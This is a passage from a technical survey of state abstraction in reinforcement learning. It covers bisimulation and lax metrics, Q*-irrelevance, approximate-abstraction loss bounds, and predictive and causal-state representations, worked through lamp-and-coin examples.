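With $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the faulty version of task A reduces to two clusters, and the error bound is 0.04. Ferns and colleagues also prove a tighter bound based on the average distance within each cluster, which is 0.01 here. The true error is about 0.0025. A lamp that is off has a value of 0.9975 in the merged MDP, compared with 0.995 and 1 in the original states.

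An accurate value for a cluster doesn't by itself guarantee good behavior. *Game-Theoretic Foundations for Undiscounted Bisimulation Metrics* (Zurek, Chen and Hanna, 2026) bounds the loss from acting on a merged model. If the optimal value and the optimal value of every action vary by at most $\varepsilon$ within each cluster, the resulting policy falls short of the optimum by at most $10\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$. Clusters whose states are all within distance $\varepsilon$ of each other meet this condition. In the example the bound is 0.4, but the actual loss is zero because the best policy still depends on the lamp alone. With a discount factor of 0.99 the bound is $100{,}000\varepsilon$, so it is not very informative for problems with a long horizon unless $\varepsilon$ is extremely small.

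The metric doesn't produce a single best partition either. In the earlier example of the three-sided die, all three cases join one cluster if the middle one is the seed, but not if the first one is. However, the metric measures how far apart the merged states are, which limits the error whichever seed one picks.

Ferns and colleagues tested the method on a grid of 25 cells and compared it with a quicker distance based on total variation. When comparing transition probabilities, the quicker distance treats any two next states that aren't bisimilar as equally far apart, however similar they are. With a discount factor of 0.1, the two methods gave similar results. With 0.9, the total-variation distance switched abruptly from merging no states to merging all of them as $\varepsilon$ grew, although it was 100 to 10,000 times faster to compute.

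### The cost of computing it

Each round of the computation solves a transport problem for every action and every pair of states. Ferns and colleagues give the running time of one round as order $|A|\,|S|^4 \log|S|$. Their 2006 paper with Castro, *Methods for computing state similarity in Markov Decision Processes*, gives a higher worst-case time for each transport problem, which raises the power of $|S|$ from four to five. Even one round therefore takes longer than finding the exact partition. The number of rounds depends on the discount factor $\gamma$. Reducing the error to at most 1% of the largest possible distance takes 7 rounds if $\gamma = 0.5$ and 459 if $\gamma = 0.99$.

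In *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Value Functions*, Ferns and Precup prove that the metric is the optimal value function of an MDP made from two copies of the original. One copy starts in $s$ and the other in $t$, and both receive the same action at each step. A coupling determines how the random outcomes in one copy are paired with those in the other, and the reward at each step is the difference between the two copies' rewards. The optimal policy maximizes the accumulated difference, and the metric is the value of that policy under the coupling that makes this maximum smallest.

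Algorithms for solving decision problems can therefore also compute the metric. Pérez (2026), in *On the Complexity of Robust Markov Decision Processes and Bisimulation Metrics*, treats the coupling as an opponent's choice in a robust MDP, a model in which the agent plans for the worst transition probabilities in a given set. Robust policy iteration evaluates a whole policy in each round and then improves it, so it needs far fewer rounds than the standard method. Pérez compared the two on Frozen Lake, a small grid-world game, with a discount factor of 0.9. For 100 states, the standard method took 143 rounds and 5,298 seconds. Robust policy iteration took about 8 rounds and 392 seconds, or 314 seconds with a test that discards actions that can't be optimal. Exact computation remains practical only for small problems. For 400 states, which make 160,000 pairs, the standard method exceeded the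 two-hour limit and robust policy iteration ran out of memory on a machine with 32 gigabytes.

### The worst action

The most common objection to the metric is that it is too pessimistic, because the maximum in $F$ is taken at whichever action separates two states most, even if no sensible agent would take that action. Suppose task A, with a working switch, has a third action, "kick", which breaks the lamp for good if the coin shows heads, with no reward from then on, and does nothing if it shows tails. An optimal agent never kicks a lamp, so "on, heads" and "on, tails" are both worth 2, as before. But kicking leads to a broken lamp from the first state and a lamp that is still on from the second. These outcomes are at distance 2, so the metric puts the original two states at distance $0.5 \times 2 = 1$, even though their optimal values are equal.

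Castro (2019), in *Scalable methods for computing state similarity in deterministic Markov Decision Processes*, considers this acceptable when safety matters, because a guarantee must then cover bad actions, but too restrictive for many practical problems. In one of Castro's examples, two states both have an optimal value of $10K$, where the reward $K$ can be arbitrarily large. The distance between them is also $10K$, so the bound gives no useful information about how their values compare. This happens partly because the metric compares only actions with the same name, while the best action is $a$ in one state and $b$ in the other.

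Task A has the same problem even without kicking. The distance between on and off is 2 because taking the same action in both copies never brings the lamps into the same state. In general the distance is $1/(1-\gamma)$, so it grows as the agent looks further ahead. With a discount factor of 0.99 it is 100, while the difference in optimal value stays at 1. Without discounting, the distance is infinite.

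Taylor, Precup and Panangaden, in *Bounding Performance Loss in Approximate MDP Homomorphisms* (2008), remove this part of the pessimism with a "lax" metric. For each action in one state, it takes the closest action in the other, whatever the actions' names:

$$d_{\text{lax}}(s,t) = \max\Big\{ \max_a \min_b \delta(s,a;t,b),\ \max_b \min_a \delta(s,a;t,b) \Big\},$$

$$\delta(s,a;t,b) = |R(s)-R(t)| + \gamma\, W_{d_{\text{lax}}}\big(P(\cdot \mid s,a), P(\cdot \mid t,b)\big).$$

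In task A without "kick", leaving the lamp alone when it is on matches flipping it when it is off, since both end with the lamp on. The other two actions also match, since both end with it off. The lax distance is therefore 1, which equals the difference in optimal value, and the same matching gives 1 in task B. Taylor and colleagues prove that the lax metric still bounds differences in $V^*$ and is never larger than the original. The lax distance between two states is zero exactly when an MDP homomorphism, which may rename actions, can merge them.

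A test of the lax metric used a cross-shaped maze of 25 cells, with a reward in the center and moves that succeed 80% of the time. The lax metric soon reduced the maze to six or seven clusters, close to the natural partition into the center and six rings of four cells each. The original metric tended to merge neighboring cells first, though these can behave quite differently.

One drawback is that, as with any MDP homomorphism, an encoder alone is not enough. The bound on the error from merging also doubles, to $4\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. And bad actions can still increase the lax distance between two states. In the version with "kick", an agent that sees tails can't break the lamp, and the closest it can come is to switch it off. The lax distance between "on, heads" and "on, tails" is therefore 0.5, although their optimal values are equal.

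Zurek and colleagues describe both metrics as a game between two players. The first picks an action to expose a difference between the states, and the second tries to hide it by picking a coupling and, in the lax version, a matching action. This allows a definition without discounting, where the contraction argument fails. The lax distance in task A is still 1 without discounting. But they construct an environment in which every state can reach every other and the lax distance between any two different states is infinite. The first player chooses which copy to control at each step and can use this to stop the copies from ever meeting. They fix this with a directed distance, in which the first player always controls the same copy. This distance bounds how much more the first state is worth than the second, but not the reverse.

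### Distances under one policy

Castro's own answer to the pessimism is to consider only the actions that a given policy $\pi$ takes. Let $R^\pi(s)$ and $P^\pi(\cdot \mid s)$ be the reward and the transition probabilities in $s$, averaged over the policy's choice of action. The fixed-policy metric satisfies

$$d^\pi(s,t) = |R^\pi(s) - R^\pi(t)| + \gamma\, W_{d^\pi}\big(P^\pi(\cdot \mid s), P^\pi(\cdot \mid t)\big).$$

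This version drops the maximum and no longer requires actions to have matching names. Under the optimal policy, the lamp is on after one step from any working state, so the distance between on and off is 1. "Kick" doesn't affect the distance because the policy never uses it.

The induction above, with the policy's averages in place of the maximum, shows that $|V^\pi(s) - V^\pi(t)| \le d^\pi(s,t)$. This bound applies only to the values of $\pi$. Suppose the policy always leaves the lamp alone. Then neither a lamp that is off nor a lamp that is broken ever gives a reward, so the distance between the two states is zero. But their optimal values are 1 and 0, because an agent could switch on the first lamp but not the second. An agent that merged the two states would have to give them the same value. The distances change as the policy improves, and they reflect optimal behavior only once the policy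 is optimal.

The original metric has the opposite limitation, since it bounds optimal values but not those of an arbitrary policy. In the ordinary version of task A, "on, heads" and "on, tails" are bisimilar, but a policy that leaves the lamp alone on heads and flips it on tails is worth 1.75 from the first and 1.25 from the second. The limitation matters when the distances are meant to help a learning agent evaluate its current policy, which is usually suboptimal.

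Once the policy is fixed, the environment is a Markov chain, and the distance between two states is a transport distance between the random processes that start from them. Suppose two copies of the chain run side by side, one from each state, with their outcomes coupled step by step. The distance is the smallest expected sum of discounted reward differences that any such coupling can achieve. *Bisimulation Metrics are Optimal Transport Distances, and Can be Computed Efficiently* (Calo, Jonsson and colleagues, 2024) builds on this view and adds an entropy term to the transport problem, which makes faster methods possible but introduces a small approximation error. Its formulation is for chains, so it too leaves out the choice of action.

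Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Bisimulation Metric for Robust Representations in Reinforcement Learning*, object to the way the fixed-policy metric compares rewards. In their example, the policy in state $s_1$ chooses equally between an action that brings 0 and another that brings 1. In $s_2$ it also chooses equally between rewards of 0 and 1, but the action that brings 1 is a different one. The average reward is 0.5 in both, and the distance between them is zero. If an encoder merges the two states, an agent that works from its output can't reproduce the policy, because the policy requires different actions in them. Their replacement averages the differences instead of taking the difference of the averages:

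$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(s),\; b \sim \pi(t)}\, |r(s,a) - r(t,b)| \quad \text{instead of} \quad \big|\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi(s)}\, r(s,a) - \mathbb{E}_{b \sim \pi(t)}\, r(t,b)\big|.$$

The new gap is never smaller than the old one, and in the example it is 0.5 instead of 0. The original zero is right for predicting values, because the two states have the same value under the policy, but it is wrong for reproducing the policy. The new reward gap between $s_1$ and itself is also 0.5, because two independent choices of action bring different rewards half the time. The new measure therefore doesn't separate a difference between two states from randomness within one.

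### Sampling instead of solving

An agent that learns from experience doesn't know the transition probabilities that the transport problem requires. It doesn't need them if every action has a certain outcome, because the solution is then the distance between the one next state from $s$ and the one from $t$. Castro's learning method relies on this and works only for deterministic environments. With random outcomes, the agent sees one next state from $s$ and one from $t$, drawn separately. Averaging the distance between such pairs evaluates a transport plan that pairs the outcomes independently, which is usually not the plan with the smallest average distance.

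Castro, Kastner and colleagues (2021), in *MICo*, make that plan part of the definition. MICo stands for "matching under independent couplings", and the distance satisfies

$$U^\pi(s,t) = |R^\pi(s) - R^\pi(t)| + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}\,[\,U^\pi(s',t')\,],$$

where $s'$ and $t'$ are independent draws of the next states under $\pi$. This is an ordinary equation for the value of a policy on pairs of states, so standard learning algorithms can solve it from sampled transitions. When the probabilities are known, each round costs order $|S|^4$, and there are no transport problems to solve. The distance still bounds differences in $V^\pi$.

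MICo gives up the link between zero distance and equivalence. In task B under the optimal policy, every state leads to a match with probability 0.9. Two independent copies that start in the same state can therefore end up in different situations, and the equation puts a match at distance 0.18 from itself. It puts a match and a mismatch at 1.18. The table compares the distances in the ordinary versions of both tasks, using the optimal policy where a distance needs one:

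| Measure | Task A, on and off | Task B, match and mismatch | Whose values it bounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difference in $V^*$ | 1 | 1 | – |
| Bisimulation metric | 2 | 1.67 | the optimal policy's |
| Lax metric | 1 | 1 | the optimal policy's |
| Fixed-policy metric | 1 | 1 | the given policy's |
| MICo | 1 | 1.18 | the given policy's |

Subtracting half of each state's distance to itself corrects the distance in task B to $1.18 - 0.09 - 0.09 = 1$. Castro and colleagues use this reduced distance to shape the representations inside neural networks, but they show that it is no longer guaranteed to bound the difference in values. Their counterexample has two states and one action. State $x$ gives a reward of 1 and then stays or moves to $y$ with equal probability, while $y$ gives no reward and always leads back to itself. The values differ by about 1.8, but the reduced distance is only about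 1.29. In randomly generated MDPs, the reduced distance exceeded the difference in values on average and estimated it more closely than either the full MICo distance or the fixed-policy metric.

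## Merging states with the same optimal action values

A bisimulation keeps two states apart if their rewards arrive at different times, even when the difference has no bearing on what the agent should do. For choosing actions, the optimal action values are enough. A $Q^*$-irrelevance abstraction therefore merges two states only if every action has the same optimal value in both:

$$\phi(s) = \phi(t) \;\Rightarrow\; Q^*(s,a) = Q^*(t,a) \quad \text{for every action } a.$$

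Bisimilar states always have the same optimal action values, because each has the same values as their shared class in the merged MDP. *Extreme State Aggregation Beyond MDPs* (Hutter, 2014) extends this result to encoders that map whole histories of observations, rewards and actions to abstract states, provided the merged process is an MDP.

States with the same optimal action values need not be bisimilar. For example, suppose the states "now" and "later" have one action each. The action in "now" gives a reward of 1 and then nothing. The action in "later" gives no immediate reward, then 2 at the next step, then nothing. With a discount factor of 0.5, both actions have value 1, so a $Q^*$-irrelevance abstraction may merge the states, although they aren't bisimilar. With a discount factor of 0.9, the values are 1 and 1.8, so it can't merge them.

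A model of the merged state is wrong about when rewards come in both original states. If it gives "now" a weight of $w$ and "later" a weight of $1-w$, it predicts an average reward of $w$ at once, followed by a reward of 2 with probability $1-w$. With a discount factor of 0.5, the merged state still has the correct value for any $w$, since $w + 0.5 \times 2(1-w) = 1$.

### Five rules, from finest to coarsest

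*Towards a Unified Theory of State Abstraction for MDPs* (Li, Walsh and Littman, 2006) orders five rules so that any abstraction that satisfies one also satisfies all the rules below it. The last column of the table shows the result of applying them to task A with the faulty switch, where "flip" fails with probability 0.01 if the coin shows heads.

| Rule | What merged states must share | Cells in the coarsest partition |
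|---|---|---|
| Model | Rewards, and transition probabilities into each cell | 4 |
| All policies ($Q^\pi$) | The value of every action under every policy | 4 |
| Optimal values ($Q^*$) | The optimal value of every action | 4 |
| Best action and value | An optimal action, and its value | 3 |
| Best action only | An optimal action | 2 |

With a working switch, all five rules produce the same two cells in task A, and likewise in task B. With the faulty switch, leaving a lit lamp alone is optimal and has value 2 whatever the coin shows, so the last two rules merge "on, heads" with "on, tails". The $Q^*$ rule separates them because flipping a lit lamp has a value about 0.005 higher on heads, even though an optimal agent would never flip it. When the lamp is off, flipping it is always optimal but has value 0.995 on heads and 1 on tails, so only the last rule also merges "off, heads" with "off,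 tails".

"Every policy" in the second row has to mean every policy that acts the same way in all states of a cell, because even bisimilar states can have different values under other policies. Hutter proves that a model-irrelevance abstraction preserves the values of every policy that meets this restriction.

If states in the same cell have equal action values under every policy that acts alike within cells, they also have equal $Q^*$. Because the action values of any such policy are equal within each cell, choosing the best action according to them gives another policy that acts alike within cells. Policy iteration repeats this step until it reaches an optimal policy, whose action values are $Q^*$.

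Each rule in the table preserves less information than the one above it. Below the model rule, an abstract state may not be enough to predict the next reward or the next cell, as "now" and "later" illustrate. Under the $Q^*$ rule, merged states may also have different values when the agent acts suboptimally. Suppose one state leads to a certain reward of 1, while another leads to a choice between 1 and nothing. An optimal agent does equally well from both, but an agent that chooses at random gets half as much on average from the second. This difference matters when evaluating an existing policy. *Forward and Backward State Abstractions for Off-policy Evaluation* (2024) introduces separate conditions for that purpose, because Li, Walsh and Littman's rules were for finding an optimal policy.

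The best-action-and-value rule discards the values of all other actions. For example, the action "kick" breaks the lamp on heads and does nothing on tails. Kicking a lit lamp is worth 1 on heads and 2 on tails, so the $Q^*$ rule separates the two states. The best-action-and-value rule can merge them, because "leave" is optimal in both and worth 2.

Walsh and colleagues built a grid world in which merging states greatly reduces their number. Each state includes the agent's coordinates $X$ and $Y$, a color and a counter, and the color and counter have $d$ possible values each. One action changes the color, with a penalty that depends on the current color. The $Q^*$ rule keeps the color because that action's value depends on it, so the number of abstract states grows in proportion to $d$, while the number of original states grows in proportion to $d^2$. The best-action-and-value rule keeps only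 $X$ and $Y$, so its number of abstract states doesn't depend on $d$. The best-action rule keeps only $X$, but planning with $X$ alone produces a suboptimal policy.

### Why Q-learning still finds the best policy

Q-learning on abstract states keeps one estimate for each cell and action. After the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$, receives reward $r$ and arrives in $s'$, it updates the estimate with a step size $\alpha$:

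$$Q(\phi(s),a) \leftarrow Q(\phi(s),a) + \alpha \Big[ r + \gamma \max_b Q(\phi(s'),b) - Q(\phi(s),a) \Big].$$

The update moves the estimate toward the target $r + \gamma \max_b Q(\phi(s'),b)$. Under $Q^*$-irrelevance the merged process need not be Markov, because what follows a cell can depend on which of its states the agent is in. Even so, the estimates don't depend on how often the agent visits each of these states, because the targets agree on average. Once the estimates are correct, the Bellman equation makes the average target from $s$ equal to $Q^*(s,a)$, which is the same for every state in the cell. For example, with a discount factor of 0.5, the target from "now" is $1 + 0.5 \times 0 = 1$ and the target from "later" is $0 + 0.5 \times 2 = 1$.

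Majeed and Hutter, in *On Q-learning Convergence for Non-Markov Decision Processes*, prove that Q-learning converges to these shared values. The expected update target depends on the history, but its error is always at most $\gamma$ times the largest error in the current estimates. All the updates therefore pull the estimates toward the same values, whatever order they come in. The proof requires bounded rewards, suitably shrinking step sizes and an agent that tries every action in every abstract state infinitely often. Li, Walsh and Littman had already proved convergence for finite MDPs, and Majeed and Hutter extend it to environments with infinitely many underlying states. They also note that merged states must have the same optimal action values, since a single estimate can't equal two different values of $Q^*$.

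One test problem has one action and four states, merged into two cells. From one state in the first cell, the process always moves to the second cell. From the other, it moves or stays with equal probability, so the cell alone doesn't determine the probability of moving. The rewards offset this difference: with a discount factor of 0.9, the state that may stay gives a reward of about 0.24 and the other gives none, so both have a value of about 4.74.

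Under the best-action-and-value rule, the targets for suboptimal actions no longer match across merged states. In the merged "on" state, the target for "kick" is 1 on heads and 2 on tails, so with a fair coin the estimate settles at 1.5. In other environments, the agent's own policy can determine how often it meets each state in a cell, so the estimate can keep changing with the policy. Walsh and colleagues report that Q-learning may then fail to converge unless the agent's behavior stays fixed. The action with the highest estimate is still optimal, because averaging a suboptimal action's values can't raise its estimate above the best action's value.

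### When only the best action is kept

Merging states that share only a best action can mislead the agent about earlier decisions. Jong and Stone (2005), in *State Abstraction Discovery from Irrelevant State Variables*, give an example with two successive decisions and no discounting. At the first decision, action $a$ gives a reward of 0 and leads to a rich state, while action $b$ gives a reward of 1 and leads to a poor state. In the rich state, both actions give a reward of 3. In the poor state, $a$ gives 0 and $b$ gives 1. The agent should start with $a$, for a total reward of 3.

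Since $b$ is optimal in both the rich and the poor state, the best-action rule may merge them. Both first actions then lead to the same abstract state, and $b$ gives 1 more immediate reward. Q-learning therefore learns to start with $b$, for a total reward of 2. More experience doesn't help, because the first decision depends on the difference between the values of the rich and poor states, and the merged state has only one value.

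The abstract states can still express an optimal policy, which is to take $a$ first and $b$ second. This explains an apparent conflict in Abel's thesis. A table lists no loss of value for the best-action rule, but a theorem states that the rule doesn't always preserve the optimal policy. The loss comes from using the abstract values to find the policy. Walsh and colleagues suggest that policy search, which doesn't rely on those values, may still work.

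Jong and Stone wanted the rule because it lets an agent ignore many details of the state. In their taxi problem, the passenger's destination makes no difference to the best action until the passenger is in the taxi. To use the rule safely, they merge states only inside an "option", an abstract action that can last for several steps. The agent chooses between options and ordinary actions using the original states, so it can learn to avoid an option where merging does harm.

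### One reward and one discount factor

The definition of bisimulation doesn't depend on the discount factor, so the same partition works for any value of it. A $Q^*$ partition, however, can fail when the discount factor changes. Suppose a third state offers a choice between moving to "now" and moving to "later", with no reward for either move. With a discount factor of 0.5, the two moves are equally good. With 0.9, moving to "later" is worth 1.62 and moving to "now" is worth 0.9. An agent that still uses the old partition can't learn that moving to "later" is better, because both moves lead to the same cell.

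Changing the rewards can have the same effect. If "later" eventually gives a reward of 3 instead of 2, its value is 1.5 at a discount factor of 0.5, while the value of "now" is still 1. A bisimulation also depends on the reward, but it remains valid after any change that gives states in the same class equal new rewards. That includes this change, because the state with the reward of 2 is in a class of its own. Neither kind of partition remains valid after the change from task A to task B, where states with the same lamp value no longer have the same reward.

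The $Q^*$ rule is also circular, because finding the cells generally requires $Q^*$, and an agent that has $Q^*$ has already solved the task. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, observe that exact abstractions often have this problem. Walsh and colleagues accept the extra computation when the partition can help with later tasks. Their algorithm solves several sample tasks, finds which variables matter in each, and keeps every variable that mattered at least once. From tasks A and B, it would keep the lamp and the screen but drop the coin. Dropping variables this way is safe only if the samples are representative, since a new task may depend on a variable that none of them needed.

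### Merging states with nearly equal values

Exact equality of $Q^*$ is as fragile as exact bisimulation, as the four cells under the faulty switch show. Abel and colleagues allow an encoder to merge states if the optimal value of each action differs by at most $\varepsilon$ between them. An agent then plans in the merged MDP, whose rewards and transitions are weighted averages over each cell, and uses the resulting policy in the original. They prove that this policy loses at most

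$$\frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2}$$

in any state, whatever the weights.

The two factors of $1-\gamma$ arise as follows. Let $e$ be the largest gap between an action's value in the merged MDP and its true value. Averaging true values over a cell introduces an error of at most $\varepsilon$, and using the merged MDP's values for the next state adds at most $\gamma e$. So $e \le \varepsilon + \gamma e$, which gives $e \le \varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$. The action that looks best in the merged MDP is therefore at most $2e$ worse than the truly best one. The agent may lose this much at every step, so its total discounted loss is at most $2e/(1-\gamma) \le 2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$.

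For the lamp encoder with the faulty switch, $\varepsilon$ is about 0.005 and the bound is 0.04, while the true loss is zero. The bound is a fifth of the one from Zurek and colleagues' result under the same condition, but it weakens quickly as the discount factor approaches 1. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no policy can lose more than $1/(1-\gamma)$, so the bound is uninformative once $\varepsilon$ reaches $(1-\gamma)/2$. This threshold is 0.25 for a discount factor of 0.5 and only 0.005 for 0.99.

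Abel and colleagues also bound the loss from merging states with nearly equal rewards and transition probabilities:

$$\frac{2\varepsilon\,\big(1 + \gamma(|S|-1)\big)}{(1-\gamma)^3}.$$

With eight states and a discount factor of 0.5, this bound is $72\varepsilon$, compared with $8\varepsilon$ for nearly equal $Q^*$. The number of states $|S|$ appears because many small differences in probability can add up. For example, suppose two states each lead to 100 possible next states with equal probability, and have none of those next states in common. Their behavior is then completely different, even though no single transition probability differs by more than 0.01.

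Even-Dar and Mansour use a construction of this type to show that the loss can be arbitrarily large however small $\varepsilon$ is. They recommend limiting the sum of the differences instead of the largest difference. With rewards of at most 1, the loss is then at most $2\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)^2$, the same bound as for merging states with nearly equal $Q^*$.

### Why the smallest approximate partition is hard to find

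Given $Q^*$, an exact partition is easy to compute by grouping states with identical action values. With a tolerance, the problem becomes NP-hard. Even-Dar and Mansour prove this by reduction from a known NP-hard problem, which is to divide a set of points into at most $K$ clusters so that no two points in a cluster are more than $\varepsilon$ apart. They create one state for each point and one action for each coordinate. The reward for taking an action in a state is the point's value at that coordinate, and every action leads to a uniformly random state. Since all transitions are identical, states differ only in their rewards, so an approximate partition into $K$ cells exists exactly when the clustering does.

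In these MDPs, $Q^*(s,a)$ is the reward plus a constant, because the future is the same after every action. Grouping states into the fewest cells so that $Q^*$ is nearly equal within each cell is therefore NP-hard too, even when $Q^*$ is known.

Even-Dar and Mansour also give a polynomial-time algorithm with a weaker guarantee. It links states that might belong together, removes links that no valid partition could contain, and merges each connected group. If every group is compact enough, the resulting partition has no more cells than the smallest $\varepsilon$-partition, but its error can be up to $\sqrt{|S|}$ times $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, the algorithm returns the original MDP, which is at most $2\sqrt{|S|}$ times larger than necessary. For an MDP with a million states, these factors are 1,000 and 2,000, so the guarantee is mainly of theoretical interest.

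Abel's approach is simpler but may not find the smallest partition. It divides the range of possible values into intervals of width $d$ and merges two states if, for every action, their values fall in the same interval. With rewards of at most 1, the loss is at most $2d/(1-\gamma)^2$. States with almost equal values stay separate if a boundary falls between those values, but the partition is well defined and easy to compute from $Q^*$.

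Fixed intervals also limit the number of cells, however many states the environment has. *Abstractions of General Reinforcement Learning* (2021) uses intervals of width $\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^2/3$ to guarantee a policy within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum, even if the environment isn't an MDP. Each action's value lies between 0 and $1/(1-\gamma)$, so there are at most about $\big(3/(\varepsilon(1-\gamma)^3)\big)^{|A|}$ cells. For two actions, a discount factor of 0.5 and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the limit is about 57,600. This limit grows exponentially with the number of actions, but a later result in the same work reduces the growth to logarithmic.

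### Trading bits against value

Another approach is to put a price on detail. Rate-distortion theory, the mathematics of lossy compression, asks how few bits are enough if some average error is acceptable. Rosas (2026), in *Adaptive state-action abstractions via rate-distortion*, applies it to states and actions together by minimizing

$$I(\bar S; S) + \lambda\, I(\bar A; S, A \mid \bar S) + \beta\, \bar\Delta.$$

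The first two terms measure how much information the abstract state $\bar S$ and abstract action $\bar A$ keep about the original state $S$ and action $A$, and $\lambda$ weights the action information relative to the state information. The last term is the average distortion $\bar\Delta$ multiplied by a constant $\beta$. Increasing $\beta$ favors accuracy over compression.

In the lamp example with the faulty switch, suppose all states and actions are equally common and the encoder either keeps or drops each variable. Keeping the lamp takes 1 bit and lowers the average distortion by about 1, so it is worthwhile once $\beta$ exceeds about 1. Keeping the coin takes another bit and lowers the distortion by only 0.0025, so it is worthwhile only if $\beta$ is above 400. Between these two values of $\beta$, the encoder that keeps only the lamp is the best of these choices.

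Rosas measures distortion with a bisimulation-type distance rather than the difference in $Q^*$. This distance bounds the error in value without requiring a solution to the task, but it also penalizes merges that the $Q^*$ rule allows. For example, with a discount factor of 0.5, the distance between "now" and "later" is 2, although they have the same value.

The method also changes $\beta$ during learning. Rosas proves that the total error in value is at most $1/(1-\gamma)$ times the sum of two parts, one from not having fully solved the abstract problem and one from the abstraction itself. The agent starts with a coarse abstraction and refines it when the first part has shrunk to about the size of the second, because more training at the same resolution would then do little to reduce the total error.

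Rosas tested this on three small benchmark problems: navigating four rooms, a taxi task, and one where the agent needs a key to open a door. Exact bisimulation merged no states in any of them. The table shows the effective number of state-action pairs each method kept, as a percentage of the original. For the adaptive method, the percentage is for the first abstraction whose policy was optimal.

| Task | Original pairs | MDP homomorphism | Adaptive method |
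|---|---|---|---|
| Four rooms | 1,664 | 95.2% | 31.8% |
| Taxi | 3,006 | 33.3% | 15.9% |
| Door and key | 1,165 | 20.1% | 13.3% |

The adaptive method can merge more than an exact homomorphism because it may distort values as long as the best policy stays the same. Most of the reduction came from merging states in the four-rooms task and from merging actions in the taxi task. All these problems are small enough to write out as tables, and the method needs a distance between state-action pairs to be defined in advance.

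### No version without rewards

Bisimulation can be adapted to an agent that records no rewards. Merged states must then produce equal observations instead of equal rewards, and the condition on transitions stays the same. The same substitution doesn't work for $Q^*$, which is a discounted sum of rewards under the best possible choices. Without rewards, there is nothing to sum and no way to determine which choices are best.

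An agent can't find the $Q^*$ partition by comparing predicted observations, even if it observes every reward. From the state "now" it observes 1 and then 0, and from "later" it observes 0 and then 2. Any rule that requires equal predictions separates these states, while the $Q^*$ rule merges them at one particular discount factor. An abstraction learned from observations may still keep enough information to recover $Q^*$, but the agent can't tell from observations alone which of the abstraction's distinctions are unnecessary for representing $Q^*$.

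## Merging states that predict the same observations

An agent that records no rewards can still learn which distinctions between situations help it predict its observations. For prediction, two situations are equivalent if, whatever actions the agent takes next, each sequence of observations is equally likely from both.

This rule can be applied without a list of states. Many agents see only part of their environment, a situation usually modeled as a partially observable MDP (POMDP). In a POMDP the state is hidden, and after each action the agent receives an observation whose probabilities depend on the action and the state reached. The agent has only its history, which is the sequence of its actions and observations so far. An encoder can map histories to abstract states just as it maps fully visible states.

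### States made of predictions

A POMDP agent usually summarizes its history as a belief, which gives the probability of each hidden state. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2001) replaces these probabilities with predictions about observations, which the agent can check. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, such as "leave the lamp, then see it on with the screen at 1 and the coin at heads". The prediction for a test $t$ after a history $h$ is the probability of the test's observations if the agent takes the test's actions. A set of tests is a predictive state representation if, after any history, the predictions for those tests determine the prediction for every other test.

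One example has five positions in a row. "Float" moves the agent left or right at random, and "reset" takes it to the right-hand end. The agent always observes 0, except that resetting when already at the right-hand end gives 1. Just after a reset, another reset is certain to give 1. After one or two floats the chance is 0.5, after three or four it is 0.375, and it falls toward 0.2 as the floats continue. No fixed number of recent steps is enough to predict this chance exactly, because the last reset may lie further back. The predictions for two tests, "reset, see 1" and "float, see 0, reset, see 1", are enough. They are neighboring terms in the sequence 1, 0.5, 0.5, 0.375 and so on, and each pair of neighbors occurs only once.

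Updating these two numbers takes a nonlinear rule. Littman and colleagues concentrate on the linear case, where every prediction is a weighted sum of the chosen ones. The example then needs five tests. They prove that a linear representation never needs more tests than the smallest POMDP model has hidden states. In a model with $n$ hidden states, the probabilities of a test from each state form a vector with $n$ entries, and at most $n$ such vectors can be linearly independent. Their algorithm extends known tests by one action and one observation, and keeps an extension only if its vector is independent of those found so far. When no extension is independent, every longer test is a weighted sum of the tests already kept. The same weights work after any history, because a test's probability after a history is the average of its vector's entries, weighted by the belief over hidden states.

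In the example with the lamp, the screen and the coin, four tests are enough. Each consists of leaving the lamp alone and then seeing heads with one combination of lamp and screen. If the agent now sees the lamp on and the screen at 1, the predicted probabilities are 0.45 for "on, 1", 0.05 for "on, 0" and 0 for the two combinations with the lamp off. The coin's present value doesn't change these predictions, so they distinguish four situations, one for each combination of lamp and screen. Littman and colleagues designate no reward, because they set out to predict a system without controlling it.

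### The coarsest partition that predicts everything

A set of tests can be sufficient even if it is not obvious that the resulting states are minimal. In *Computational Mechanics*, Shalizi and Crutchfield (2001) prove that causal states are minimal for processes without actions. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for every possible future. One can find these states by grouping pasts that give the same probabilities for the next observation, then splitting the groups by their probabilities for the next two observations, then the next three, and so on.

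Causal states hold as much information about the future as the whole past does. Any other partition of the pasts that predicts equally well must be finer, except on pasts that have probability zero. If one of its cells mixed pasts from two causal states, the prediction from that cell would be an average of two different distributions. The entropy of such an average is higher than the average of the two entropies, so the cell would leave more uncertainty about the future than the causal states do. The causal states are therefore the coarsest sufficient partition, and any equally simple sufficient partition coincides with them. This result assumes that the partition must predict futures of every length. If only the next few observations matter, a coarser partition may be enough.

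The current causal state and the next observation determine the next causal state. If two pasts give every future the same probability, this includes the futures that begin with a given observation, so their predictions still match after that observation occurs. An agent can therefore update its causal state after each observation without storing the past.

Barnett and Crutchfield (2014), in *Computational Mechanics of Input-Output Processes*, add inputs. A past includes inputs and outputs, and two pasts are equivalent if they give the same probabilities for future outputs for every sequence of future inputs. With actions as inputs and observations as outputs, this is the same as requiring equal predictions for all tests. This definition produces the same four classes in the lamp example. Because it conditions on the inputs, the classes don't depend on how the agent chooses its actions.

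The memory needed to store the current class depends on the agent's behavior. Barnett and Crutchfield measure it by the entropy of the current causal state. An agent that flips the lamp at random visits all four classes equally often, so storing the class takes 2 bits. If the lamp starts on and the agent never touches it, the agent visits only two classes, and storing the class takes 1 bit.

### What each part of an observation reveals

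Prediction compares the past with the future, but one can also compare the parts of a single observation with each other. Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, do this to find out when two agents that make the same predictions, but explain them with different internal variables, can translate one variable into the other. Let $X_1, \dots, X_n$ be parts of what the agents observe, and let $\Lambda$ be a variable in one agent's model. The variable is a natural latent if it meets two conditions:

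- **Mediation:** the parts are independent of one another given $\Lambda$. For example, many rolls of the same die are independent given how the die is biased.
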